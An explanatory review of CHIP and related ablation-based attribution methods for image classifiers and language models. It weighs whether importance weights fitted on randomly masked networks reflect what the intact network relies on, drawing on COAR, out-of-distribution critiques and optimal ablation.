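# Does channel importance learned from randomly masked networks show what the network relies on?

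## How a channel's importance is learned from a perturbed dataset

A channel's importance is a number expressing how much that channel, one internal part of an image classifier, matters when the classifier assigns a picture to a class. It is used in interpretability research, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In one family of methods, researchers switch off random sets of channels in a trained network, record how its predictions change, fit a simple model to the record, and treat the fitted weights as importance. *CHIP* (Cui, Wang and Wang, 2019) develops this method for two well-known classifiers.

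### Channels, predictions and masks

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer slides small learned filters across its input, and each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. A channel's activation is its value for a given image, either at one position or over the whole grid. VGG16, a classifier with 16 layers of learned weights, has 64 channels in its first convolutional layer and 512 in its last. A pooled activation is the average of a channel over all its positions, so it measures how strongly the channel responded but not where.

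The network outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of these exponentials over all classes, so the results are positive and add up to one. Each class's probability therefore depends on every logit. The probability of "bullfrog" can fall because the bullfrog logit fell, or because the "tree frog" logit rose while the bullfrog logit stayed the same.

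Ablating a component means replacing its activation with a value that does not come from the current input, often zero. A mask is a list of zeros and ones that specifies which of a layer's channels the experimenter closes (sets to zero) and which stay open.

When the intact network, with every channel open, runs on real images, it produces only certain combinations of activations. These make up its natural distribution, and an out-of-distribution activation is an internal state outside it. Masking can easily create such states by combining active and zeroed channels in ways that real images don't. For example, perhaps no photograph makes the channels for fur and snout respond at full strength while the channels that are normally active with them stay at zero. The zeros themselves are common, because VGG16 turns negative values into zero, which leaves many channels at zero on any given photograph.

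A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complicated one, in the hope that the simple model's parts will serve as an explanation. Much of this work follows LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2016. LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, hides random subsets of the patches, runs the classifier on each altered image, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which patches were visible. A patch with a large coefficient counts as important. Inspired by LIME, Cui and colleagues hid channels inside the network instead of patches of the image. They objected that the result of hiding pixels depends on how the image is divided, and that it leaves the network's internal features unexplained.

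### The perturbed dataset

For a layer with K channels, a mask is a vector d of K zeros and ones. Cui and colleagues picture it as a row of gates directly behind the layer. If Aₖ is the grid of channel k, the next layer receives dₖAₖ, which is the channel itself when the gate is open (dₖ = 1) and a grid of zeros when it is shut (dₖ = 0). The filters and all later weights keep their trained values, so masking only removes part of the network's internal signal.

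For each mask, Cui and colleagues first draw the number of open channels uniformly at random, then draw which channels those are. In a layer of 512 channels, a mask is thus as likely to leave 10 open as 250 or 500. Tossing a fair coin for each channel would instead leave close to 256 open nearly every time. They mask one layer at a time and keep the gates in all other layers open.

For each combination of image and mask they store five things, and the collection is the perturbed dataset:

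- the image X;
- the mask d;
- the pooled gated activations z, where zₖ is the average of dₖAₖ over all positions, and so equals the ordinary pooled activation for an open channel and zero for a closed one;
- the intact network's output for every class, f(X);
- the masked network's output for every class, g(X, d).

The paper calls f and g "predictions" but doesn't specify whether they are logits or softmax probabilities. They are most naturally read as probabilities, because the method takes square roots of f, which would be undefined for negative logits, and Cui and colleagues describe f as the prediction that an image belongs to a class.

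The VGG16 experiment used the training images of the 2015 ImageNet competition, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, with between 732 and 1,300 photographs per class. It used 100 masked networks per image, or roughly 130 million in total ("around a hundred million" in the paper). It is not quite clear whether different images share masks. One sentence in the paper describes running every image through every masked network, but that would take more than 10¹⁴ runs, so each image almost certainly went through only a hundred.

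This leaves each class with between about 73,000 and 130,000 masked runs on its own training images, which is plenty for estimating the weights of a linear model with at most 512 of them. But 512 channels can be masked in about 10^154 different ways. The runs cover almost none of these masks, and the surrogate's predictions for the rest all depend on the assumption that channels contribute additively.

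*Extremal perturbation* methods also attribute predictions to channels, but they search for a good mask, whereas CHIP draws many random ones. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) describes a version that optimises a channel mask for each image, averages the masks over all images of a class, and takes the channel with the highest average as the most important for that class. This version doesn't use regression or a set of randomly masked networks, but like CHIP, it runs the network on internal states that an experimenter has altered.

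### The fit

For each class c, CHIP looks for the K weights w that minimise

½ Σₙ h(dₙ) Σₛ fᶜ(Xₛ) [w·zₛₙ − gᶜ(Xₛ, dₙ)]² + λ‖w‖₁

where s runs over the images, n runs over the masks, and fᶜ and gᶜ are the outputs for class c. The weight wₖ is the importance of channel k for the class.

The square bracket contains the surrogate and its error. The surrogate multiplies each pooled gated activation by a weight and adds up the products. Fitting adjusts the weights to bring this sum, w·z, close to the masked network's probability for the class. For example, suppose a layer has four channels whose pooled activations on an image are 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and 0, and the fitted weights are 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. With every gate open, the surrogate gives 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. Closing only the second channel removes 0.2 and leaves 0.7, while closing only the first removes 0.6 and leaves 0.3.

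The second channel has the larger weight, but closing the first lowers the predicted probability three times as much. The term "importance" makes this easy to miss. CHIP's weight is the change in predicted probability per unit of pooled activation, so the surrogate's estimate of the drop from closing a channel on a particular image is the weight times the activation. LIME's coefficients do not need this conversion because they apply to the presence or absence of a patch.

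The formula also has no constant term, so when all channels are closed and every z is zero, the surrogate outputs a probability of exactly zero, whatever the real network outputs in that state.

The factor fᶜ(Xₛ) determines how much each image counts. An image on which the intact network gives zebra a probability of 0.9 counts ninety times as much towards the zebra weights as one on which it gives 0.01. The formula doesn't use true labels, so a horse that the network classifies as a zebra counts as a zebra picture. That seems right if the aim is to explain the network, including its mistakes.

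The factor h(dₙ) decides how much each mask counts:

h(d) = exp(−‖d − 1‖²/σ²)

Here 1 stands for the vector of all ones, the intact network. Since d contains only zeros and ones, ‖d − 1‖² is the number of closed channels. A mask that closes m channels gets the weight exp(−m/σ²), so masks close to the intact network count for more, much as LIME gives more weight to lightly altered pictures. Cui and colleagues do not report a value for σ, although it determines whether the fit mostly describes lightly masked or heavily masked networks. The distance also doesn't depend on how active a channel is, so closing a channel that was already silent on the image adds as much distance as closing the most active one.

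The last term, λ‖w‖₁, is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights multiplied by a constant λ. It pushes small weights to exactly zero, which leaves each class with a short list of channels. Cui and colleagues justify the penalty by arguing that features in deep networks are sparse by nature, and that an interpretation has to be simple for people to understand it. A zero weight is some evidence that the network does not use that channel if the network really does use few channels per class, but not if the zeros are there for the reader's convenience. The paper gives no value for λ either, so it is hard to judge which reason accounts for more of the zeros.

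Finding the minimum is routine because each class is a separate convex problem, with no false minima in which a solver could get stuck. The algorithm keeps two copies of the weights and alternates between them. It updates the first copy by solving a weighted least-squares problem. It then moves each weight in the second copy towards zero by a fixed amount, setting any weight smaller in magnitude than that amount to zero. A correction term pulls the two copies together, and the cycle repeats. If CHIP's weights are misleading, poor optimisation is unlikely to be the cause. The doubt is about whether the weights at the minimum show what the network relies on.

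### From weights to pictures

Cui and colleagues use the weights to produce a saliency map, an overlay that highlights the regions of an image that supposedly matter for a class. For a new image, they multiply each channel's grid by the channel's weight for the class and add up the results, Σₖ wₖAₖ. *DiffCAM* (2025) describes all the methods that grew out of class activation mapping as weighted sums of feature channels that differ in where the weights come from. Grad-CAM, the main method CHIP is tested against, takes them from gradients, which measure how sensitive the class prediction is to small changes in each channel for the image being explained. CHIP's weights come from the whole dataset and stay the same for every image.

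CHIP can also produce maps for earlier layers, where Grad-CAM's maps tend to highlight the background. Cui and colleagues show maps from five depths of VGG16. Edges and textures stand out in the shallowest, and a dog's eyes and ears stand out in deeper ones. They multiply the map from the first convolutional layer by the map from the last to produce Refined CHIP, which is sharp enough to show a zebra's stripes.

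The sum Σₖ wₖAₖ combines activations Aₖ from the intact network, with every gate open, with weights wₖ fitted to networks with gates shut. This mismatch deserves more attention than the paper gives it, because nothing in the procedure checks that the weights still hold for the intact network.

### What the evidence tests

Cui and colleagues' principle is that blocking the channels that are important for a class will make the prediction for that class drop dramatically. This is plausible for trained networks, but the method relies on the reverse inference, that a drop in the prediction shows the blocked channels are important. That inference is safe only if nothing else makes predictions drop. One obvious alternative cause is that the masks have put the network into a state that its training never covered.

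Cui and colleagues' main quantitative evidence comes from a localization test, which involves drawing a box around the object in an image using a network trained only on class labels. The saliency map for the predicted class is cut off at a threshold, and a box is drawn around the largest region above it. Each method uses the threshold that works best for it. A box is correct if it overlaps sufficiently with one drawn by a human annotator. On the 50,000 validation images, Cui and colleagues report an error of 51.45% for CHIP when only the network's first guess counts, against 56.47% for Grad-CAM. Two older methods that also work backwards through the network did worse, at 61.11% and 70.92%. With five guesses allowed, CHIP's error is 40.16% and Grad-CAM's is 46.35%.

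The gap between CHIP and Grad-CAM is somewhat larger than it looks. VGG16's first guess at the class is wrong on 30.12% of these images. If a box with the wrong label counts as an error, as is usual in this contest, those images are errors whichever saliency map is used. On the remaining images, CHIP's boxes miss about 31% of the time and Grad-CAM's about 38%. CHIP was fairly clearly better than its competitors at finding objects without box labels.

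None of this tests reliance, meaning how the intact network uses a channel when it classifies natural images. A human-drawn box records where the object is, not which parts of the picture the network used. Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes largely by the blue sky around them. A faithful map would highlight the sky and score badly, while a map that always highlighted the aeroplane, regardless of what the network used, would score well. In a similar case from the paper, Cui and colleagues criticise LIME because its explanation for an aeroplane includes the sky. This may be a flaw in LIME, or it may equally be that VGG16 does use the sky, and the score can't be used to determine which.

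The same difficulty is even plainer in their second test, on Inception-V3, a network that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. The test compares the regions each method highlights with objects that human annotators outlined and that count as critical for the scene. For images of a valley, Grad-CAM and LIME highlight the mountains and get low scores, while CHIP gets higher ones. But mountains are a good cue for a valley, and the network might well have learned to use them. Cui and colleagues rightly describe this experiment as a subjective check on whether the interpretation matches human knowledge, and the same description fits the box contest.

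A second weakness is that a box constrains the weights very little. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels, and on a photograph with one prominent object, many of the active ones probably respond somewhere on that object. Many different weightings will then produce a bright region in about the right place, and thresholding the map and reducing it to a box removes the differences between them. A set of weights could therefore misstate the role of most individual channels and still locate the object.

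Broader evidence on saliency maps supports the same conclusion. *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, a LessWrong post, reviews studies of whether saliency methods help predict how a network will respond to certain inputs. It finds that some methods usually fail and others succeed only occasionally. This finding is about saliency methods in general and may not apply to CHIP, but it suggests that a map's plausibility is weak evidence that it describes the network accurately.

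Cui and colleagues also examined the weights themselves, comparing the important channels for bullfrog, tree frog and zebra in the last convolutional layer of VGG16. For each class, only a small subset of channels had sizeable weights. The two frogs shared more of these channels than tree frog and zebra did, both among the ten highest-ranked channels per class and among all channels with more than a thousandth of the top weight.

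Three hand-picked classes are a small sample, and almost any class-sensitive measure would show the same pattern. Pictures of frogs look alike and presumably excite many of the same channels, so ranking channels by their average activation on each class, with no masks or regression, would probably also put the two frog classes close together. The L1 penalty also produces some of the sparsity. The overlap shows that the weights are not noise, but it doesn't show whether they describe the intact network or its masked versions. A network with half its channels masked would still respond more similarly to two kinds of frog than to a frog and a zebra, as long as it could recognise anything at all.

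Measurements of the masked networks would bear directly on this question, but Cui and colleagues do not report how far the masked activations lie from natural ones, how often the masked networks still classify correctly, or how closely w·z tracks g. They also fill closed channels only with zero, so they do not test whether the ranking depends on that choice.

Their later papers build on the method without revisiting this point. *Feature-flow Interpretation of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, by Cui, Wang and Wang, takes CHIP's weights for the last convolutional layer as given and traces the selected channels back through earlier layers. It then judges the channels by how well their active regions overlap with body parts outlined by humans. For bird heads in the deepest layer tested, the overlap summed over fifty images is 10.8 for the channels the method selects and 5.5 for the most active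 channels, an average of about 0.22 against 0.11 per image on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a real improvement in how readable the selected channels are, again measured against human outlines.

*Interpreting Bottom-up Decision-Making of CNNs via Hierarchical Inference* (Wang, Cui and colleagues) reuses the random closing of channels and the same exponential weighting, but applies them to one image at a time. Its linear model predicts how strongly a visual concept, such as an object or one of its parts, shows up in the next layer. The paper also makes explicit CHIP's unstated assumption that a smooth enough network function is approximately linear within a small region, so a linear fit summarizes it fairly there. This is true of smooth functions, but a state with a large random share of the channels at zero may be far from the intact one, and smoothness alone doesn't show that the two are close.

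Nobody outside the group seems to have published a test or criticism of CHIP on distribution shift, although a full citation search might find one. The arguments on either side therefore come mostly from work on other methods that ablate parts of networks, and applying them to CHIP takes some care.

### Three readings of the weights

CHIP and similar methods learn channel weights from randomly masked networks, but views differ on whether these weights show what the intact network relies on when it classifies natural images. One view is that they do, because closing a channel is a real intervention on the network, and its effect over many random masks shows how much the channel contributes. A second view is that the weights describe the behaviour of a damaged network, because the masks create internal states that no image produces, and this alone may change the predictions. A third view is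 that a channel has no single importance, because each choice of mask, fill-in value and output defines a different quantity.

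## The view that learned importance shows what the network relies on

On this view, if a channel has a large weight for "zebra", the intact network uses that channel to recognise zebras. The best support for this comes from how experimenters choose the masks.

### Masks as randomised interventions

Suppose a researcher recorded activations and predictions on ordinary photographs without masking any channels. The activation of a channel that responds to dry grass would rise and fall with the predicted probability of a zebra, because zebras tend to stand in grass, even if no later layer used that channel to recognise zebras. A regression on this data could not easily separate the effect of the grass channel from that of a channel that responds to stripes, because few of the photographs would show grass or stripes alone.

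Cui and colleagues draw their masks at random, without regard to the image. The grass channel is therefore as likely to be closed on a zebra photograph as on any other, and the stripe channel stays open in many of those runs. If the zebra probability stays high in those runs, the grass channel was contributing little. Randomised drug trials use the same reasoning. A coin toss determines who gets the drug, regardless of the patient's health, so a systematic difference between the groups must come from the drug.

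CHIP has only part of this advantage. Its surrogate uses the gated activations, which vary with both the image and the mask, but the experimenters randomise only the mask. This matters because the linear surrogate won't have exactly the right form, and its errors will vary from image to image. A channel whose natural activation happens to vary with those errors can then get weight even if it has no effect on the prediction. Fitting a separate surrogate to each image avoids the problem, because then only the masks vary.

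### Redundant channels

Random masks also close many channels at once, which matters when channels can substitute for each other. Suppose a later unit computes score = max(a₁, a₂), and on some image a₁ = a₂ = 2. The score stays at 2 if either channel closes alone but falls to 0 if both close. An experimenter who closes one channel at a time would conclude that neither matters, although together they produce the entire score.

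With random masks, closing the first channel doesn't change the score when the second is open, but lowers it by 2 when the second is closed. If the second is open half the time, closing the first lowers the score by 1 on average. By symmetry, the second channel's average effect is also 1, and the two effects add up to the full score.

Trained networks do contain such redundancy. Some language models have backup attention heads, the parts that move information between words, which matter little until an experimenter removes the heads that normally do the job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tests ways of finding these backups in one model. The best score computed on the intact model ranked a backup above a non-backup about 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A score that compares the model before and after the primary heads are removed did so about 94% of the time. *Every Ablation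 Is a Dose* (2026) also warns that ablation can understate a component's importance, because later components adjust.

Scores based only on the model without its primary heads did so just 76% or 77% of the time, so most of the gain came from the contrast with the intact model. CHIP's weights lose that contrast because they average over masks in which a channel's partner is open and masks in which it is closed. As a result, two redundant channels with an average effect of 1 each look the same as two independent channels that each add 1.

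*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) recovers the difference by fitting interactions as well as separate effects. In the max example, the full description gives each channel an effect of 2 and subtracts 2 when both are open. In a language model answering multiple-choice questions, the method could remove more attention heads than a purely linear fit allowed. So joint masks detect redundancy, but a linear surrogate can't represent it as redundancy.

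### A layer where the worry cannot arise

The main worry about masked networks is that later layers may respond strangely to combinations of activations they never met in training. This can't happen to the logits if all that follows is a weighted sum. Many classifiers end this way: they compute every channel's pooled activation (a step called global average pooling) and pass the results to a single linear classifier. The logit for class c is then

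s꜀ = b꜀ + Σₖ v꜀ₖ zₖ

where v꜀ₖ is the classifier's weight for channel k and b꜀ is a constant. Closing channel k lowers the logit by exactly v꜀ₖzₖ, whatever else is closed. A channel with a pooled activation of 4 and a classifier weight of 0.5 contributes 2 to the logit in the intact network, and it also contributes 2 when 300 other channels are closed. (If the weight is negative, closing the channel raises the logit.)

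*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) sanity-checks its importance measure on the case where the output is a weighted sum of hidden units. Each unit's importance should then be its weight times the change in its value from a chosen baseline. A regression of the logits on randomly masked pooled activations passes this check, given enough masks and no penalty on its weights.

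VGG16's last convolutional layer does not have this property. Its output goes through max pooling and then three fully connected layers, and the first two of these set negative values to zero. For example, a hidden unit might add two channels, subtract 3, and output zero if the result is negative. With both channels at 2, it outputs 1. Closing one channel lowers the output to 0 if the other is open but changes nothing if the other is already closed, so the effect depends on the rest of the mask. VGG16 has thousands of such units after its last convolutional layer. Its first fully connected layer also has separate weights for each position in the image, so closing a channel can have different effects on two photographs with the same pooled activation.

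Even when the logits are exactly additive, a fit to softmax probabilities may not recover the classifier's weights. A channel that adds 2 to every class's logit has a large classifier weight for zebra, but masking it leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A channel that raises only the horse logit has a zebra weight of zero, but masking it raises the zebra probability.

The size of a channel's effect also depends on which other channels are closed. Suppose there are two classes, the zebra logit is 6 above the horse logit, and a channel contributes 2 of that lead. Closing the channel lowers the zebra probability from 0.998 to 0.982. If other closed channels have already cut the lead to 1, closing the same channel lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.27, a drop about thirty times as large. CHIP appears to fit probabilities, so its weights would mix these small and large effects even in a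 network with a purely additive last layer.

The additive layer therefore shows only that masking doesn't always distort importance. Masks are unnecessary where the guarantee holds, because anyone can read the weights directly from the trained classifier.

### COAR

For deeper layers, support for this view comes from experiments, the most extensive of which are in Shah, Ilyas and Mądry's *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024). Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), ablates random sets of components throughout a network and fits a linear model to the results. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) groups COAR with LIME as a linear approximation learned from perturbations.

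COAR is a better test than CHIP for several reasons. It fits a separate model to each image, using only the mask as input, and includes a constant term. For classifiers, it predicts the margin (the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any other class), so softmax doesn't compress the effects. It also ablates a small share of all the network's components at once, whereas CHIP closes on average half the channels of one layer.

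In the convolutional networks, a component is one filter, and ablating it means setting its weights to zero. The networks tested are standard ResNets, which rescale each filter's output using stored averages, so a filter with zero weights outputs a constant that can be nonzero. Ablating a filter is therefore not quite the same as closing its channel.

Shah and colleagues fitted each model to between 50,000 and 200,000 ablations per example. They then drew new random ablations and measured the correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

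| Network and task | Components | Share ablated | Correlation on new ablations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small photographs in 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 2,306 filters | 10% | 0.74 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-2, predicting the next word in short stories | 64,512 weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.85 |
| Phi-2, yes/no questions about a passage | 55,552 blocks of weight vectors | 2.5% | 0.66 |

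COAR also beat all four competing methods on a vision transformer, an image classifier built from attention heads. These are good results for a linear model of a very nonlinear system, although a correlation of 0.65 leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. On ResNet-50, adding up the effects of ablating each filter alone gave a correlation of only 0.34.

### What predicting new masks establishes

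A defender of the first reading can argue that redundancy, which single ablations miss, explains the gap between 0.65 and 0.34, and it may explain part of it. But COAR's masks would reveal little redundancy of this simple kind. In the max example, if the second channel is closed only 5% of the time, the first channel's average effect is 0.1, not 1.

The gap could also mean that a ResNet-50 without 1,136 of its filters works differently from one missing a single filter. Single ablations seem to stay close to the intact network's behaviour. For 100 images in a GoogLeNet classifier, Dhamdhere and colleagues multiplied each leading filter's activation by its gradient, both taken from the intact network. The products had a correlation of 0.92 with the drop in the logit when they ablated each filter alone. If ResNet-50 is similar, the scores that most closely reflect the intact network's behaviour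 predict COAR's masked networks badly.

Held-out masks can't settle this, because they come from the same sampler as the masks used for fitting. Accurate predictions on them show that the surrogate models the masked networks well, but not that it describes the intact one. Suppose the two channels in the max example have activations of 3 and 2. The intact score is 3, and it would stay at 3 if the second channel were at 1 or 0. With each channel open half the time, the linear fit gives the first channel an effect of 2 and the second an effect of 1. Its predictions correlate with the masked scores at 0.91, better than any result in the table, but it assigns a third of the total effect to a channel that makes no difference to the intact score on this image.

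COAR's sampler creates another difficulty because every mask for a given fit closes the same number of components. With four components and exactly one closed each time, adding 1 to all four weights and subtracting 3 from the constant leaves every prediction for these masks unchanged but raises the prediction for the intact network by 1. The data therefore determine the differences between the components' weights, but not the surrogate's prediction for the intact network. CHIP avoids this problem by varying the number of open channels.

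COAR is strong evidence that linear models can predict the effects of ablation, but Shah and colleagues don't claim that it shows what the network relies on. They note that ablating a component by setting its weights to zero isn't the same as removing it, because this shifts activations off-distribution in a systematic way. Their stated goal is to predict the change in output that this shift causes. They also warn that ablating too many components can leave a model that no longer represents the original. In their vision experiments, they chose the share of components to ablate by checking how far accuracy fell and how well outputs before and after ablation correlated.

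### Evidence closer to the intact network

Some of their other results do bear on that step. On ResNet-18, they halved the activations of randomly chosen components instead of zeroing the weights. This changed the outputs much less, but the resulting attributions were very similar to the earlier ones and also predicted the effects of zeroing. This suggests that the attributions don't depend on using the more drastic intervention. But halving moves each activation in the same direction as zeroing, so the comparison provides little evidence about other replacement values.

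The editing experiments are better evidence, because they close few components and then run the network on ordinary images. Shah and colleagues use the attributions to find components that matter for a target set of images but not for a reference set, and then ablate only those:

- Ablating eight of ResNet-50's 22,720 filters cut its accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66% to 20% and preserved its overall accuracy.
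- For every ImageNet validation image that ResNet-50 misclassified, a small edit could correct the prediction, at a median cost of 0.2% in accuracy.
- In a classifier of hair colour that did badly on blond men, ablating 26 filters raised accuracy on its worst group from 47% to 85%, while overall test accuracy fell by 5%.

General damage can't explain such selective effects, because the network still classifies almost everything else correctly. But an edit can change a prediction without identifying what produced it. The hair-colour edit, for example, might make the network more likely to predict "blond" in general, which would improve accuracy on blond men and reduce it somewhat elsewhere.

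Their backdoor experiment is stronger evidence, because they knew in advance what the network relied on. They trained a ResNet-18 on images in which half of the aeroplanes carried a small blue square. Adding the square to test images cut accuracy from 89% to 37%, because the network misclassified other objects as aeroplanes. Ablating 25 filters restored accuracy on these images to 84% and changed accuracy on clean images by no more than 1%. If the ablation had only suppressed the answer "aeroplane", clean accuracy would have fallen by several points, since a tenth of the test images show aeroplanes. For this one planted feature, COAR very probably found filters that the intact network was using.

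In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) later applied COAR's linear form to image generators. Regression would have required too many generated images, so they estimated each parameter's contribution as its value times its gradient in the intact model. After they zeroed the highest-scoring parameters for English springer spaniels, a separate classifier recognised 1.4% of the requested springers, down from 93.8%, while accuracy on other classes fell from 76.4% to 71.9%. Selective edits are possible without masked networks, so a successful edit doesn't validate the regression in particular.

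In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply much the same method as COAR to attention heads. They zero random sets of heads, measure accuracy on a task, and fit a linear model with an L1 penalty. They assume that few heads matter for a task and that those heads' effects roughly add up. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the five heads their method ranked highest for mathematics cut accuracy on school-level word problems by about 41 percentage points, but cut accuracy on general benchmarks by only 1 point.

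Two of these heads accounted for most of the loss. Nikankin and colleagues had already singled out both in a separate study of arithmetic in the same model, which found that one tends to attend to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. We can observe where a head attends without ablating anything, so this agreement is some of the best evidence that a fit to random ablations can identify parts the intact model uses.

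Their method also picked out heads that have little to do with any one task. When Bair and colleagues zeroed one head in the second layer of the same model, accuracy fell by 81 points on mathematics, 63 on code and 38 on general benchmarks. On the word problems, the model often repeated a single sentence of its reasoning. On one programming benchmark it answered every question with the same function for testing prime numbers, and on another it produced repeated backticks, the marks that set off code in text. Bair and colleagues filter out such heads before reporting the heads for a task. Without that filter, a head that the model needs to answer coherently would rank among the most important heads for mathematics.

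## The view that it shows how a damaged network behaves

Bair and colleagues' filter reflects a suspicion that a drop in accuracy may show only general damage. On the second view, this suspicion applies to all importance weights learned from masked networks. Training adjusts a network only in response to its outputs on training images, so it does not correct strange outputs in states that no image produces. If an experimenter closes half the channels in a layer and the zebra probability falls, the fall may show nothing about how the network recognises zebras in photographs.

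### From masked pixels to masked channels

Researchers first raised this objection about pixels. A common way to test an importance map was to replace the pixels it ranked highest with a fixed colour and see how far the classifier's accuracy fell. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) pointed out that the altered images come from a different distribution than the training images, so accuracy could fall either because the images have lost information or because the classifier has never seen images like these.

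They measured how much the second cause can matter by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% accuracy to 0.5% on the altered ones, while networks trained from scratch on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels held enough information for most of the original accuracy, so missing information can't explain most of the first network's drop.

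Hooker and colleagues proposed testing importance maps by removing the top-ranked pixels from every image and training a new network on the altered images. They acknowledge that the new network is not the one whose importance map is being tested. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry the maps are.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought the objection needed a better argument. They say that when replacing features lowers a single trained model's confidence, the replacement is clearly the cause, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They think the problem lies in how people interpret importance scores. People expect a score to reflect what the model learned from data, but on inputs unlike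 any in the training set, the output also depends on the random initial weights and the designer's settings, whose influence no data has corrected.

Their example is a language model trained to classify the sentiment of single words. To measure a word's importance, the experimenter replaces it with a mask symbol and compares the model's outputs for the two. The symbol never appeared on its own in training, so the training data did not determine the model's output for it.

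Hase and colleagues then trained models on randomly masked texts as well as ordinary ones. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on ordinary test inputs by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets. It also changed how important words appeared to be. The researchers used a random search to find the words whose removal most lowered a model's confidence on a set of yes/no questions about passages. Removing those words lowered confidence by about 56 points in ordinary models and by about 32 in models trained on masked texts. The difference may not be entirely an artefact, because training on masked texts may also teach a model to spread its reliance over more words.

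The mask can also resemble a real object. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, report that ResNets tend to classify a photograph as a maze or a crossword when scattered square patches of it are blacked out. Hiding patches at random lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy faster than hiding the most relevant regions first, because those regions are contiguous and look less like a maze when hidden.

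To avoid this, Balasubramanian and Feizi applied the mask at every layer, so that the network processes only the visible part of the image. ResNet-50 then kept more than 70% accuracy with half the patches removed. But zeros inside the network also produced high activations along the edge of the mask, probably because the sharp border between real activations and zeros triggered edge-detecting filters, so they filled the border with averages of neighbouring values. CHIP avoids this artefact because closing a whole channel leaves no border within it. But the next layer's filters combine many channels and can still respond oddly when some are missing.

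*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that, in language models, there is no general reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an internal component. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, object more generally that researchers who intervene on a network's internals assume the altered states are realistic for that network, often without testing this. They call a departure from natural activations harmless if the later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in ways the experiment doesn't detect. They stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. An unnatural state doesn't undermine the claim that zeroing a channel lowers the zebra probability, but it may undermine the claim that the network uses that channel to recognise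 zebras.

The two kinds of departure are hard to tell apart in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that in a real network nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason, so a method meant to sort them cannot be checked against known answers.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that "out-of-distribution" is too blunt a description for internal components. The value of one neuron can usually be worked out almost exactly from the others in its layer, so changing it alone nearly always creates a state that no input produces. They ask instead how the replacement value makes performance worse, and distinguish two effects:

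- **Deletion.** The original value carried information about this input that later computation uses, and the replacement removes it.
- **Spoofing.** The replacement inserts information about the input. In one kind of spoofing, this makes the network treat the input as if it were a different input. In the other, the new information conflicts with what the remaining components convey, and the network treats the input in a way it never treated any training input.

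Li and Janson want a measure of importance to capture only the effect of deleting a component's information. Their example is a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, a sensible classifier gives each label a probability of 0.5, and its loss is log 2, about 0.69. If an experimenter instead inserts the component's value from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1, and its loss is infinite. Both interventions remove the same information, but the second also adds false information.

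The second state can be natural, since the other input may produce exactly the same activations. Spoofing can therefore happen within the natural distribution. Conversely, an unnatural replacement causes no spoofing if it has the same effect on later layers as the original value.

To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson use what they call optimal ablation, replacing a component with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest, on average, to those of the intact model. Any replacement chosen without regard to the input removes all the information the component carried about that input, so if replacing the component with zero does more damage than using the best constant, the extra damage must come from spoofing. In a small language model, they found that this extra damage was usually much larger than the damage done by the best constant.

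They also consider training a network with dropout, which switches off random units during training, so that the network learns to treat zero as a sign of missing information. Zeroing a component would then measure the effect of deleting it fairly accurately. But dropout also encourages a network to spread the same work over many components, so the explanation would describe a different and perhaps less interpretable network. VGG16 was trained with dropout, but only in its first two fully connected layers, which come after every channel that CHIP masks.

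### A channel that feeds a silent term

A network with two channels shows how much the replacement value can matter. Suppose that on natural images the channels always have equal activations, a₁ = a₂ = a, and that a is 1 on half the images and 2 on the other half. The network computes

score = a₁ − 3·ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. On every natural image a₁ − a₂ is zero, so the second term is silent and the score is simply a.

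Setting a₁ to zero makes the score 0, because the difference a₁ − a₂ is then negative and the second term stays at zero. The score drops by 1 on half the images and by 2 on the others, an average of 1.5. Setting a₂ to zero makes the second term nonzero. The score becomes a − 3a = −2a, so it drops by 3 or by 6, an average of 4.5. By this measure a₂ is three times as important as a₁.

Now suppose the experimenter replaces a channel's activation with its mean, 1.5. Replacing a₁ lowers the score on an image with a = 1 to 1.5 − 3 × 0.5 = 0, a drop of 1, and the score on an image with a = 2 to 1.5, a drop of 0.5. Replacing a₂ leaves the score unchanged when a = 1 and lowers it to 2 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5 when a = 2, a drop of 1.5. The average drop is 0.75 for both channels, so they look equally important.

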